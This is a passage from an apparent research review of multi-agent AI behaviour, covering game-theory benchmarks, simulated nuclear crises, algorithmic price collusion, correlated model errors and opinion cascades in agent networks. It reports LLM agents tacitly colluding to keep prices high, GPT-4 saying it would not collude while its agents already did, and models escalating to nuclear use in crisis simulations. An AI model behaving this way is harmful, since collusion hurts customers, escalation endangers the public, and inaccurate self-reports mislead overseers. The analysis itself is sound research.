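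The way the games were presented had a large effect on the models' choices. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of best results in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 10.6 points on average. When given only the payoffs, models made the selfish choice in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. In coordination games, shuffling the order of the options lowered the rate of best results by 10.5 points, which suggests that some models had been matching by picking whichever option came first.

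This helps explain why *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found less cooperation than the benchmark did. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma or three similar games, recent models almost never cooperated, and only the older GPT-4o often did. *CoopEval* used abstract games and told each model to maximise its own points. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, chose well in 59 percent of the benchmark's story-based prisoner's dilemmas. A company that tells its agent only to maximise profit may therefore get behaviour closer to *CoopEval*'s results.

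### Simulated crises

Experiments with longer conflicts often have models play governments. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues summarise, AI agents controlled eight nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, even when they started from a neutral scenario and had peaceful options. Arms races developed quickly. Other 2024 studies found that language models often responded more aggressively than people in military simulations.

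Newer models have also escalated. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models were willing to use nuclear weapons, though they rarely launched an all-out strategic attack. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Under pressure, models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none accommodated its opponent or withdrew.

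Conflict also accelerated when both sides' threats were highly credible. This fits the game of chicken, where a visible commitment to go straight works only if the rival can still swerve. Deterrence between AI-advised governments would therefore need to leave both sides a way to back down.

It is harder to say what these models would do in a real crisis. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each reached the best result in 91 percent of the chicken scenarios in Cobben and colleagues' benchmark, so the same models can look cautious in one set-up and aggressive in another. A model that plays a national leader may be continuing a familiar story, and its moves also depend on the role and options the designers give it. As in the race games, researchers would need to check that the model can follow the situation before calling its moves a strategy.

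*AI Arms and Influence* argues that such simulations are useful only when researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Having people and models play the same crisis would help separate the effect of the player from that of the scenario. But governments are more likely to use models as advisers than as commanders, so the most relevant experiment would measure how a model's advice changes the decisions of experienced officials. The advice could improve those decisions. Hammond and colleagues note that robust AI systems might avoid some human errors of judgement by considering more outcomes and estimating their own uncertainty well.

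### High prices without an agreement

Customers benefit when sellers fail to cooperate. But sellers can keep prices high without communicating, through the same threat of retaliation that can keep developers careful in a repeated race.

Suppose two sellers each pay 1 to make a product. If a seller charges *p* and its rival charges *q*, it sells 7 − 2*p* + *q* units. The competitive price is 3, because neither seller can then gain by changing only its own price. Each sells 4 units at a margin of 2 and earns 8. If both charge 4, the price that maximises their joint profit, each sells only 3 units but at a margin of 3, and earns 9. A seller that charges 3 while its rival charges 4 sells 5 units and earns 10, and the rival earns 6:

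| | B charges 4 | B charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 4 | 9, 9 | 6, 10 |
| A charges 3 | 10, 6 | 8, 8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round both sellers charge 3. If they meet every day, they can instead follow the grim trigger, where each charges 4 until somebody cuts the price and 3 forever after. The high price then lasts if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. As in the repeated race, this threshold is the one-time gain from a cut (10 − 9) divided by the difference between the payoff from cutting and the punishment payoff (10 − 8).

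(A seller free to choose any price would cut to 3.25 and earn 10.125 that day, which raises the threshold slightly, to 0.53.) Sellers who can see each other's prices can collude without meeting or exchanging messages, and if the collusion holds, they never have to carry out the threat.

Equal prices alone do not prove collusion. Two sellers who compete fully in this example also charge the same price, and prices move in parallel when costs or demand change. A high price can also mean that a seller has not yet discovered that a lower one would earn more. In the economic theory behind the example, prices stay high because each seller expects a price cut to bring retaliation. Some researchers define collusion more broadly, as any case in which algorithms learn to charge more than the competitive price without anyone designing them to. That definition covers the harm to customers, but to prevent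 it, a regulator also needs to know why prices stay high.

### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that fairly simple programs can learn to charge prices above the competitive level. They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit each choice tends to bring. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the programs learned to punish price cuts, and the punishments faded over several periods. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether companies would use them.

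Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the same kind of market. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and kept notes for themselves, but could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation. Both agents soon charged more than the competitive price.

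Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. One prompt stressed profit a second time, and another mentioned that a lower price usually means more sales. Agents given the first prompt charged more and earned close to the highest possible joint profit. When the researchers repeated the test with the first prompt using GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. Profits rose 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

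To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier moments in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set its price higher by about 5 percent of a monopolist's margin. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered the price by a similar amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone cannot explain changes in opposite directions. The text these agents write to themselves therefore influences their prices.

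The evidence for actual retaliation is weaker. With the prompt that stressed profit, an agent responded to a 10-cent cut by its rival with a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. If the rival's price stayed low, the response would grow to about 2 cents, which is much milder than the threat in the example. When agents with different prompts competed, the one whose prompt mentioned extra sales charged less and earned more. The high prices may therefore depend more on the models' tendency to avoid price wars than on any punishment they would actually face.

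### How easily collusion breaks down

Most of these experiments use nearly identical sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether high prices survive when sellers differ, mainly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made some agents patient and others short-sighted by instructing them to maximise profit over different periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level, percent |
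|---|---|
| two patient agents | 22 |
| two short-sighted agents | about 0 |
| one patient, one short-sighted | 10 |
| one with more market data than the other | 7 |
| a patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2 to 8 |
| a larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21 |
| three patient agents | 36 |
| four patient agents | 11 |
| five patient agents | 3 |

In the worked example, collusion depends on how patient the sellers are and how quickly they notice a price cut. A seller with a discount factor (δ) below 1/2 will cut its price whatever its rival threatens. If a seller notices a cut only after two days instead of one, its rival earns 10 twice before the punishment begins, and the minimum δ needed for collusion rises from 0.50 to 0.71. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model face the same problem when they can hide new models from each other. Better visibility therefore makes it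 easier for developers to hold back together, but also for sellers to keep prices high.

Other results are harder to explain. Three sellers charged more than two did, although collusion is usually harder with more sellers. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not lower prices either, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Diversity among AI systems is therefore not a general protection against collusion. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two agents had different prompts, and when both were instructed to prefer early profits to later ones. That instruction is much milder than telling an agent to care only about the short term.

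German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28 percent in areas with two competing stations. Assad and colleagues, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found an increase only where all the local competitors had adopted the algorithms. This suggests that the algorithms were affecting each other, since a better forecast of demand should help a station even if its rival has no algorithm. However, station owners chose when to adopt the algorithms, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would provide.

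Sellers can coordinate on more than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models selling several products divided the market without communicating directly, each specialising in some of the products. Models that can send messages may also use them to collude, as they did in a test by the company Andon Labs that Fish and colleagues cite.

### Reputation, contracts and mediators

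When cooperation is desirable, designers can change the game so that selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues compare several ways to do this. In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

Suppose a mediator offers to choose for the players. It publicly commits to cooperate for both if both accept, and to defect on behalf of a player who accepts alone. If the other player accepts, accepting yields 2 and refusing yields at most 1. If the other player refuses, accepting yields the same payoff as defecting. Accepting is therefore never worse than refusing.

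A contract can achieve the same result by moving payoffs between the players. If a player who defects alone must pay 2 to the other, it keeps only 1 of its 3. Cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1, whatever the other player does. When the game is repeated, players can retaliate against a defector, as with the two sellers. Reputation extends this to games where partners change, because each player can see how its new partner treated others.

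In theory, all of these can support full cooperation among rational players. Tewolde and colleagues tried them on six models in four games. In the table, 0 means that everybody defects and 100 that everybody cooperates. The last column shows the result after repeated rounds of selection in which the more successful models became more common:

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
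| none | 7 | 2 |
| reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23 | not measured |
| reputation, direct record only | 32 | not measured |
| repetition with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| mediator | 70 | 100 |
| contract | 80 | 100 |

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated the more cooperative models, but with one it helped because models that cooperated successfully earned more. This makes the approach more robust than training each agent to be kind, which fails if some developers don't do it. But the test environment enforced every contract and guaranteed that the mediator acted as promised, and agents outside it would need somebody to do both.

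Reputation worked badly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Giving them more information about a partner's history made the results slightly worse. Review systems that work among people may therefore fail among agents that do not reward good behaviour.

Cobben and colleagues also tested remedies by describing them in the scenario text. Adding a mediator that only recommends a choice to each player raised the average rate of best results across six models from 62 to 93 percent. In a prisoner's dilemma, a recommendation does not change the payoffs, so a selfish player should ignore it. Almost a third of the scenarios are prisoner's dilemmas, so the models must have cooperated in most of them to reach 93 percent. They probably followed the recommendation because it came from a trusted source, which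 would also make them vulnerable to a dishonest mediator.

Contracts raised the average by only 3 points, partly because they backfired in chicken. When models read that the other side would swerve, many went straight. Both sides had received the same assurance, so the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6 to 38 percent. Non-binding messages raised it to 26 percent. Communication helped the agents in the fishery agree on limits, but in chicken a player can exploit the other's promise to swerve.

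All these mechanisms could also help sellers exploit their customers. If competing companies let the same service set their prices, that service can act as their mediator. In its case against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, the US Justice Department targeted the sharing of information between competitors. The pricing experiments give some support to this approach, since unequal access to data lowered prices.

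Telling agents not to collude is a simpler but probably less reliable remedy. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents did respond to such instructions, but Pierucci and colleagues cite work in which instructions alone failed when collusion was profitable, while rules enforced by an outside system during trading reduced it. Asking a model beforehand whether it would help a user collude is not enough either. GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not, although GPT-4 agents in their experiment had already kept prices high.

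## Similar agents making the same choice

AI agents that run on the same or similar models tend to make the same decision at the same time. Because of this, they can do harm without responding to each other, unlike sellers that keep prices high. The result looks like miscoordination, even if the agents don't share a goal.

### The capacity game

The standard model of this problem is named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. *Shedding light on El Farol* describes a version in which 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. Any forecast that everyone believes will be wrong. For example, if all the customers expect a quiet evening, they all go. In the closely related minority game, players choose between two options, and those who pick the less popular one win.

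Suppose four agents each decide whether to request computing power from a system that can serve two of them. Each makes a request half the time. If they decide independently, there are 16 equally likely combinations. Four of these contain three requests and one contains four, so the system overloads 5 times in 16, or 31 percent of the time. If all four always make the same choice, the system overloads half the time and is idle the other half. Testing any single agent would not reveal this difference, because each agent makes a request half the time in both cases.

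For *N* agents that each make a request with probability *p*, the variance of total demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the variance by 10.9, while average demand stays the same.

### Language models in the bar

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four language models played this game for 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the capacity and saw recent demand, but could not communicate. With four agents and a capacity of two, the system overloaded in 72.5 percent of rounds with larger models and 53.8 percent with smaller ones.

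Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason alike and therefore make the same choices. But correlation alone cannot produce an overload rate of 72.5 percent. An overload takes at least three requests, so four agents that each make a request half the time can cause one in at most two thirds of rounds. These agents must have made requests more than half the time, and the scoring gave them a reason to. An agent gained a point if it made a request when there was room or held back during an overload, and otherwise lost a point. Against three rivals that choose at even odds, making a request earns a point half the time, while holding back earns one only an eighth of the time. Four agents following these incentives independently would each make a request about 65 percent of the time in equilibrium and overload the system in 57 percent of rounds, which is slightly worse than the smaller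 models did.

Agents that tend toward the same choice can also overload a system, even if their choices don't vary together. In games with three agents and a capacity of one, groups of agents instructed to be optimistic overloaded the system in 89 percent of rounds, although their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Groups of cautious agents overloaded it in 25 percent.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their 43 runs differed in model size but also in the number of agents, the capacity, the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness. Any of these other differences could explain the gap between larger and smaller models, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for that gap. Some of the models were already old in February 2026, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a version of GPT-4 from April 2024. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. An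 overload rate of 72.5 percent means the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds, but the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models in a cluster that averages 21 percent.

### The same news for everyone

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran a cleaner test with newer models in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. In the test, a server has recovered from a failure, but the status report still lists it as down. Nine agents each have one job and one last chance to submit it, either to the recovered server, which can take six jobs, or to a second server, which can take two. All nine see a correct record that the recovered server has just completed a job.

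Together the servers could complete eight jobs. With GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly every valid request went to the recovered server, so each group completed about six jobs and the second server went unused. This is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would be certain to succeed, rather than having a six-in-nine chance. Agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but favoured the smaller one, and averaged 4.9 jobs. Nine agents that independently chose the recovered server 74 percent of the time would average 7.4 jobs.

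The agents could not see one another's choices. They chose alike because they had identical instructions and the model responded to them in the same way each time. To vary the instructions, the researchers gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Sol chose the recovered server 74 percent of the time with shared numbers and 73 percent with different ones, but its groups completed 5.1 jobs with shared numbers and 7.3 with different ones. As in the four-agent example, the collective result changed even though individual behaviour hardly did. Gemini's results also improved with different numbers, while the numbers did not affect Haiku's choices.

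Asking agents to think about the others can make the outcome worse. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 agents running on GPT-5.4-mini chose daily between two identical roads, which take 60 minutes each if traffic splits evenly. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. With an added warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, about 96 percent of the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did, even after 100 rounds.

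Groups of 20 people given the same warning still split almost evenly between the roads, and their trips took about 62 minutes. Some people consistently followed the warning and others consistently went against it, which may have kept the roads balanced. The size of the effect also depends on the model. The warning lengthened trips by only 3 to 5 minutes for Claude and Gemini agents, whereas GPT-6 Luna agents at the default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without it.

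### Do different models make different mistakes?

Agents from competing companies can still fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. Some of this agreement may come from flawed tests, since good models that all give the correct answer are marked wrong together when the official answer is wrong.

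*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Consulting more models therefore adds less information than their number suggests. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. The divisor is the same factor that increases the swings in demand in the capacity game. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Correlations between pairs can still understate the danger. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2 percent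 of maths problems, about twice what the pairwise correlations predict, though this rests on only 17 problems.

Mixing model families helps only a little. Suppose two models check claims and wrongly accept false ones with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two agents each accept 20 percent of false claims, both accept the same 4 percent when their errors are independent, 9.8 percent when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, and 8.2 percent when it is 0.26. Halving both error rates at the higher correlation would reduce the overlap to 4.2 percent, so accuracy can matter more than diversity. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used classifiers that read models' internal activity and measured a drop in correlation of this size when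 they paired models from different families. Shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier they rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Test answers only imperfectly predict how agents will share a resource. In the server experiment, Haiku and Gemini tended toward opposite choices, so a group containing both might have done better than a group of either model alone.

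### One algorithm for every employer

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is that one flaw affects everyone at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without such a failure, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms, in random order, each hire one candidate.

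For a simple example, suppose that one candidate on a long list is worth 1 to a firm and all the others are worth 0. A firm's own recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first half the time, and a shared algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. Otherwise, the candidate ends up far down the list. If both firms use their own recruiters, the second firm has a fresh chance to find a candidate the first one missed, so one of them hires the candidate 75 percent of the time. If both use the algorithm, the second firm repeats the first one's mistake, and the figure is 70 percent. The expected payoffs are:

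| | B uses recruiter | B uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A uses recruiter | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.325, 0.525 |
| A uses algorithm | 0.525, 0.325 | 0.35, 0.35 |

The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and both use the algorithm. The dilemma arises only if the algorithm finds the candidate between 67 and 75 percent of the time. At least one firm would not use a less accurate algorithm, and both would benefit from a more accurate one.

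The harm is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms lose about 4 percent of the value of their hires, and under one common model of ranking errors they lose nothing. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies.

Another worry is that every firm will reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if every firm ranked applicants at random. But random ranking is a poor baseline, because good recruiters would also reject the same unsuitable applicants. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes such exclusion more likely.

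### Trading on the same signal

*The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, treats the bar problem as a toy market in which going to the bar stands for buying. It cautions that some of the model's assumptions about behaviour may not hold in real finance. In a falling market, buyers are the scarce capacity.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint account of this "flash crash" that September. One firm's automated programme was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, at a pace tied to trading volume and regardless of price. High-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and so made the programme sell faster. As prices fell, many other automated systems stopped trading, as their designers had intended.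 Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together they removed so many buyers that some shares briefly sold for a cent. (US authorities later said that a trader's fake orders had also contributed.)

It was enough that many of these programs followed a similar rule in response to the same prices, even though they were not copies of one another. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make trading more correlated and deepen market stress. The Bank of England raised a similar concern in April 2025. The correlated forecasting errors make these concerns plausible, but they do not show that AI traders would all sell at once, since traders differ in what they own, how long they plan to hold it and how much they can afford to lose.

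### Diversity, randomness and spare capacity

The drawback of diversity is that somebody has to use the second-best model. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that agents using a mixture of models overload a shared resource more often than identical agents when the resource can serve fewer than about half of them, and less often when it can serve more. But the seven agents used very small, old models, and the results for "identical" agents were calculated by assuming that each flips its own coin, which removes the correlation that makes identical models risky.

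Agents can also differ in the information they receive. In the road experiment, when 5 of 20 agents received a warning and the rest received only travel times, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when no agent was warned and 95 when all were. Including people can also make choices more varied, though the benefits may be unequal. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

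Randomising is easy, but agents must do it. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a number below 0.22 to use the second server and all others to use the recovered one, Sol and Haiku completed about 7.5 of 8 jobs. A rule that instructed only the first group lowered Luna's result from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of the other agents also chose the second server. Self-interest can also discourage randomising. In the four-agent game, an agent whose rivals all flip coins scores best by making a request every time. Making requests less often reduces overload but wastes capacity. If each agent made a request only 30 percent of the time, the system would overload in 8 percent of rounds, but at least 40 percent of its capacity would go unused on average.

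A central scheduler could fill both servers exactly if it knew their current capacity and the agents obeyed it, but it would be a single point of failure. Spare capacity requires less coordination. In the server experiment, crowding did no harm when only six jobs remained or when rejected agents had time to try again. Stock exchanges also give traders time to try again by halting trading when prices move too fast, but this hurts anyone who urgently needs to trade.

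## Spread through networks of AI agents

Similar agents can fail together without any contact. When agents read one another's messages, an error or an opinion can also spread to agents that would not have arrived at it alone. How far it spreads depends on which agents are linked and how much it takes to persuade them.

### Two kinds of threshold

In a threshold cascade, an agent changes its behaviour once a certain share of its contacts have changed theirs. If the threshold is one quarter, an agent with four contacts or fewer changes as soon as one of them does, while an agent with five to eight contacts needs two. If every agent has four contacts, a single agent that changes converts all of its contacts, which convert theirs, until the change has reached everyone with a path to the first agent. With five contacts each, the change stops at the first agent, because it is only a fifth of each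 neighbour's contacts.

Duncan Watts gave a general condition in 2002: a cascade can grow from a very small start if each newly converted agent converts more than one other on average. (With four links it can convert three, since the fourth link leads back to the agent that converted it.)

In an epidemic model, each contact transmits with some chance, independently of the others. This fits an error that one convincing message can pass on. Agents also recover, for example when they notice the error, and may later pick it up again. Spread persists roughly when the ratio of the transmission rate along each link to the recovery rate exceeds 1 divided by the network's largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue measures how quickly the number of routes through the network grows with their length. On a ring, a route can continue in two directions at every step, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 and the threshold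 is 0.5. In a star with 100 leaves around a centre, a route has 100 choices at the centre and one at each leaf. The number of routes therefore grows 100-fold every two steps, or 10-fold per step on average, so the largest eigenvalue is 10 and the threshold is 0.1.

Agents in both networks have about two links on average, but the error persists far more easily in the star. If the ratio is *r*, the centre passes the error to about 100*r* leaves before it recovers, and each leaf passes it back with a chance of about *r*. Each round trip therefore multiplies the number of leaves with the error by about 100*r*², which is more than 1 when *r* is above 0.1.

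The rule is approximate because it treats the states of neighbouring agents as independent. The error dies out quickly below the threshold, but it may also die out above it. On a very long ring, the ratio has to exceed about 1.65 for the error to persist, because the neighbours of an agent with the error often have it already.

Extra links help an epidemic spread, but they can stop a threshold cascade because each contact becomes a smaller share of an agent's contacts. Whether cutting links would make a group of AI agents safer therefore depends on how the agents respond to their contacts.

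### How an agent responds to its contacts

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this response directly. They asked Mistral 7B, a small open model, to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. The model saw a post, was told that *m* of the *k* accounts it followed supported the post, and answered whether it would share it. The four posts were short political statements, two on migration, one on defunding the police and one on gun rights. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*, for *k* up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

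The agents followed neither a fixed share nor a fixed number of contacts. The table shows the point at which sharing became more likely than not, with the range across the four posts:

| Contacts | Share of contacts needed, percent | Number of contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 to 34 | 6 to 7 |
| 50 | 18 to 29 | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8 to 12 | 12 to 18 |

An agent shared a post at most 1 percent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post.

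The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post on gun rights, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time, compared with at most 23 percent for the other posts.

### Forecasting a cascade

Baumann and Starnini used these measurements to forecast how far each post would spread. An agent that declines to share gets another chance whenever one more of its contacts shares. If *f*(*m*) is the chance that it shares when *m* contacts have, the chance that it has shared by then is

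1 − (1 − *f*(1)) × (1 − *f*(2)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*)).

With chances of 10, 30 and 50 percent at one, two and three contacts, for example, the total after three is 69 percent.

The next step is a mean-field calculation, which replaces each agent's actual contacts with average ones. Let ρ be the fraction of agents that share the post at the start, and *q* the chance that the agent at the end of a random link ends up sharing it. Then

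*q* = ρ + (1 − ρ)*A*(*q*),

where *A*(*q*) is the chance that an agent joins in if each of its other contacts has shared with probability *q*. In a network where agents have different numbers of contacts, *A* is an average that gives more weight to well-connected agents, because more links lead to them. Starting from *q* = 0 and recalculating until *q* stops changing gives the final result.

Suppose every agent has four contacts and shares a post once two of them have. An agent at the end of a link has three other contacts. If each of them has shared the post with probability *q*, the chance that at least two have is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. If 10 percent of agents share the post at the start, *q* settles at one sixth and the post reaches 22 percent of the network. If 12 percent share it at the start, the post reaches every agent. The tipping point is when one ninth of agents, or 11.1 percent, share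 it at the start.

To test the forecasts, Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents and queried the model for every decision. They used random networks with an average of two or five links per agent, and scale-free networks with about six. The forecasts closely matched the simulations, including the tipping points, although the post about the police and one of the posts about migration spread slightly earlier than forecast. On the scale-free networks, 6 to 15 percent of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network, depending on the post.

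Forecasts that ignored how many contacts each agent had were very inaccurate. When the researchers averaged the response across contact counts in the scale-free networks, without weighting by the number of agents, the predicted tipping point fell to 1 percent or less. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11 percent of the network but 94 percent of this average, and a smaller share of their contacts is enough to persuade them. Weighting the average by the number of agents lowered the error in the predicted reach, but only from 14 to 9 percentage points across all networks and posts.

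Previous studies measured the response in a single large group, an approach that also failed here. Baumann and Starnini applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. When they treated it as a response to the share of contacts, every post spread throughout every network from a start of 0.5 percent, but when they used the number of contacts instead, the posts hardly spread.

The averaged response can also underestimate spread. On the sparsest network, the post about gun rights went from about 1.6 percent of agents to 73 percent. The averaged response did not predict this because it understates how easily one contact persuades an agent with few other contacts. While sharers were rare, each new sharer of this post persuaded about 0.79 others, close to the value of 1 in Watts's condition. The range for the other posts was 0.03 to 0.33. The direction of the error depends on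 the post, so no single correction can fix it.

The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect their decisions. Baumann and Starnini say this is why they expected the full forecast to be accurate. Its accuracy is therefore less informative than the failure of the simpler forecasts, although that failure comes from one small model with one prompt on artificial networks.

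### Conventions that no agent prefers

Agents with a memory are harder to test, because their behaviour depends on whom they have met. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied such agents with the naming game. Two agents, drawn at random from a group that usually has 24 members, each pick a name from a list. They gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few games, and its instructions do not mention a wider group. Even so, the whole group soon settles on one name.

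In one version, the only names were Q and M. Agents without any memories chose the two about equally often, but most groups settled on M:

| Model | Single agents choosing M, percent | Groups settling on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn Q, percent | Committed agents needed to overturn M, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49 | 40 | 2 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51 | 40 | 0 | 42 |
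| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 26 | 21 | 21 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50 | 36 | 46 | 67 |

The Llama models are clearly biased, but the evidence of bias in Claude is weak, since 40 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least this uneven about 8 percent of the time.

With Llama 3.1, the bias appears in the third game. After a success, an agent nearly always repeats the name it used, and after a failure it nearly always switches to its partner's. But an agent that failed first with M and then with Q picks M 85 percent of the time, while one that failed first with Q and then with M picks Q only 45 percent of the time. This asymmetry makes M slightly more common, so more agents succeed with it and keep using it.

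In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how a model responds to every possible memory of its last few games. This let them simulate large groups without querying the model again, and the simulations closely matched groups of real language models. Across 11 pairs of words and four models, groups sometimes amplified a single agent's preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference when a single agent had none.

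Testing a small group can also mislead. Individual GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between one pair of words, but small groups settled on one particular word 63 percent of the time, and the largest groups always chose it. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

### Committed minorities

The last two columns of the table show what share of agents must always use the other name to overturn a convention. Theoretical models put this share at 10 to 40 percent, and an experiment with people found 25 percent. Among the language models it ranged from zero to 67 percent, so in some cases a minority was not enough. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure.

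These groups were all well-mixed. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the measured responses to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. On a scale-free network of 10,000 agents, committed agents had to make up a median of 3 percent of the population to overturn a convention if they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent if placed at random, and 35 percent if they held the least-connected positions.

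These numbers are closer together when the minority is measured by its share of links instead of its share of agents. The simulation repeatedly picks a random link and lets the two agents play, so an agent with 50 links plays ten times as often as one with five. Based on the paper's figures on the distribution of links, the minority holds about 16 percent of all link ends in each of the three cases. A minority's share of the interactions may therefore matter more than its share of the population. However, this pattern holds only for the medians; the averages (9, 21 and 37 percent) fit it less well.

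For most of the models, a convention was easier to overturn on a network than in a well-mixed population. With Phi-4, overturning the weaker of two conventions took a median of 26 percent of agents in a well-mixed population, but 10 percent when each agent had four fixed contacts. Llama 3.1 was an exception, as overturning its stronger conventions took 24 percent in a well-mixed population and 31 percent with four fixed contacts.

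Network structure also affected whether agents agreed. Large groups of Llama agents never settled on either "young" or "old" when they were well-mixed, but always settled on one of them on sparse networks where most agents had similar numbers of contacts. When Passaro and colleagues shuffled the contacts before every game, the agents again failed to agree.

### When a group stays wrong

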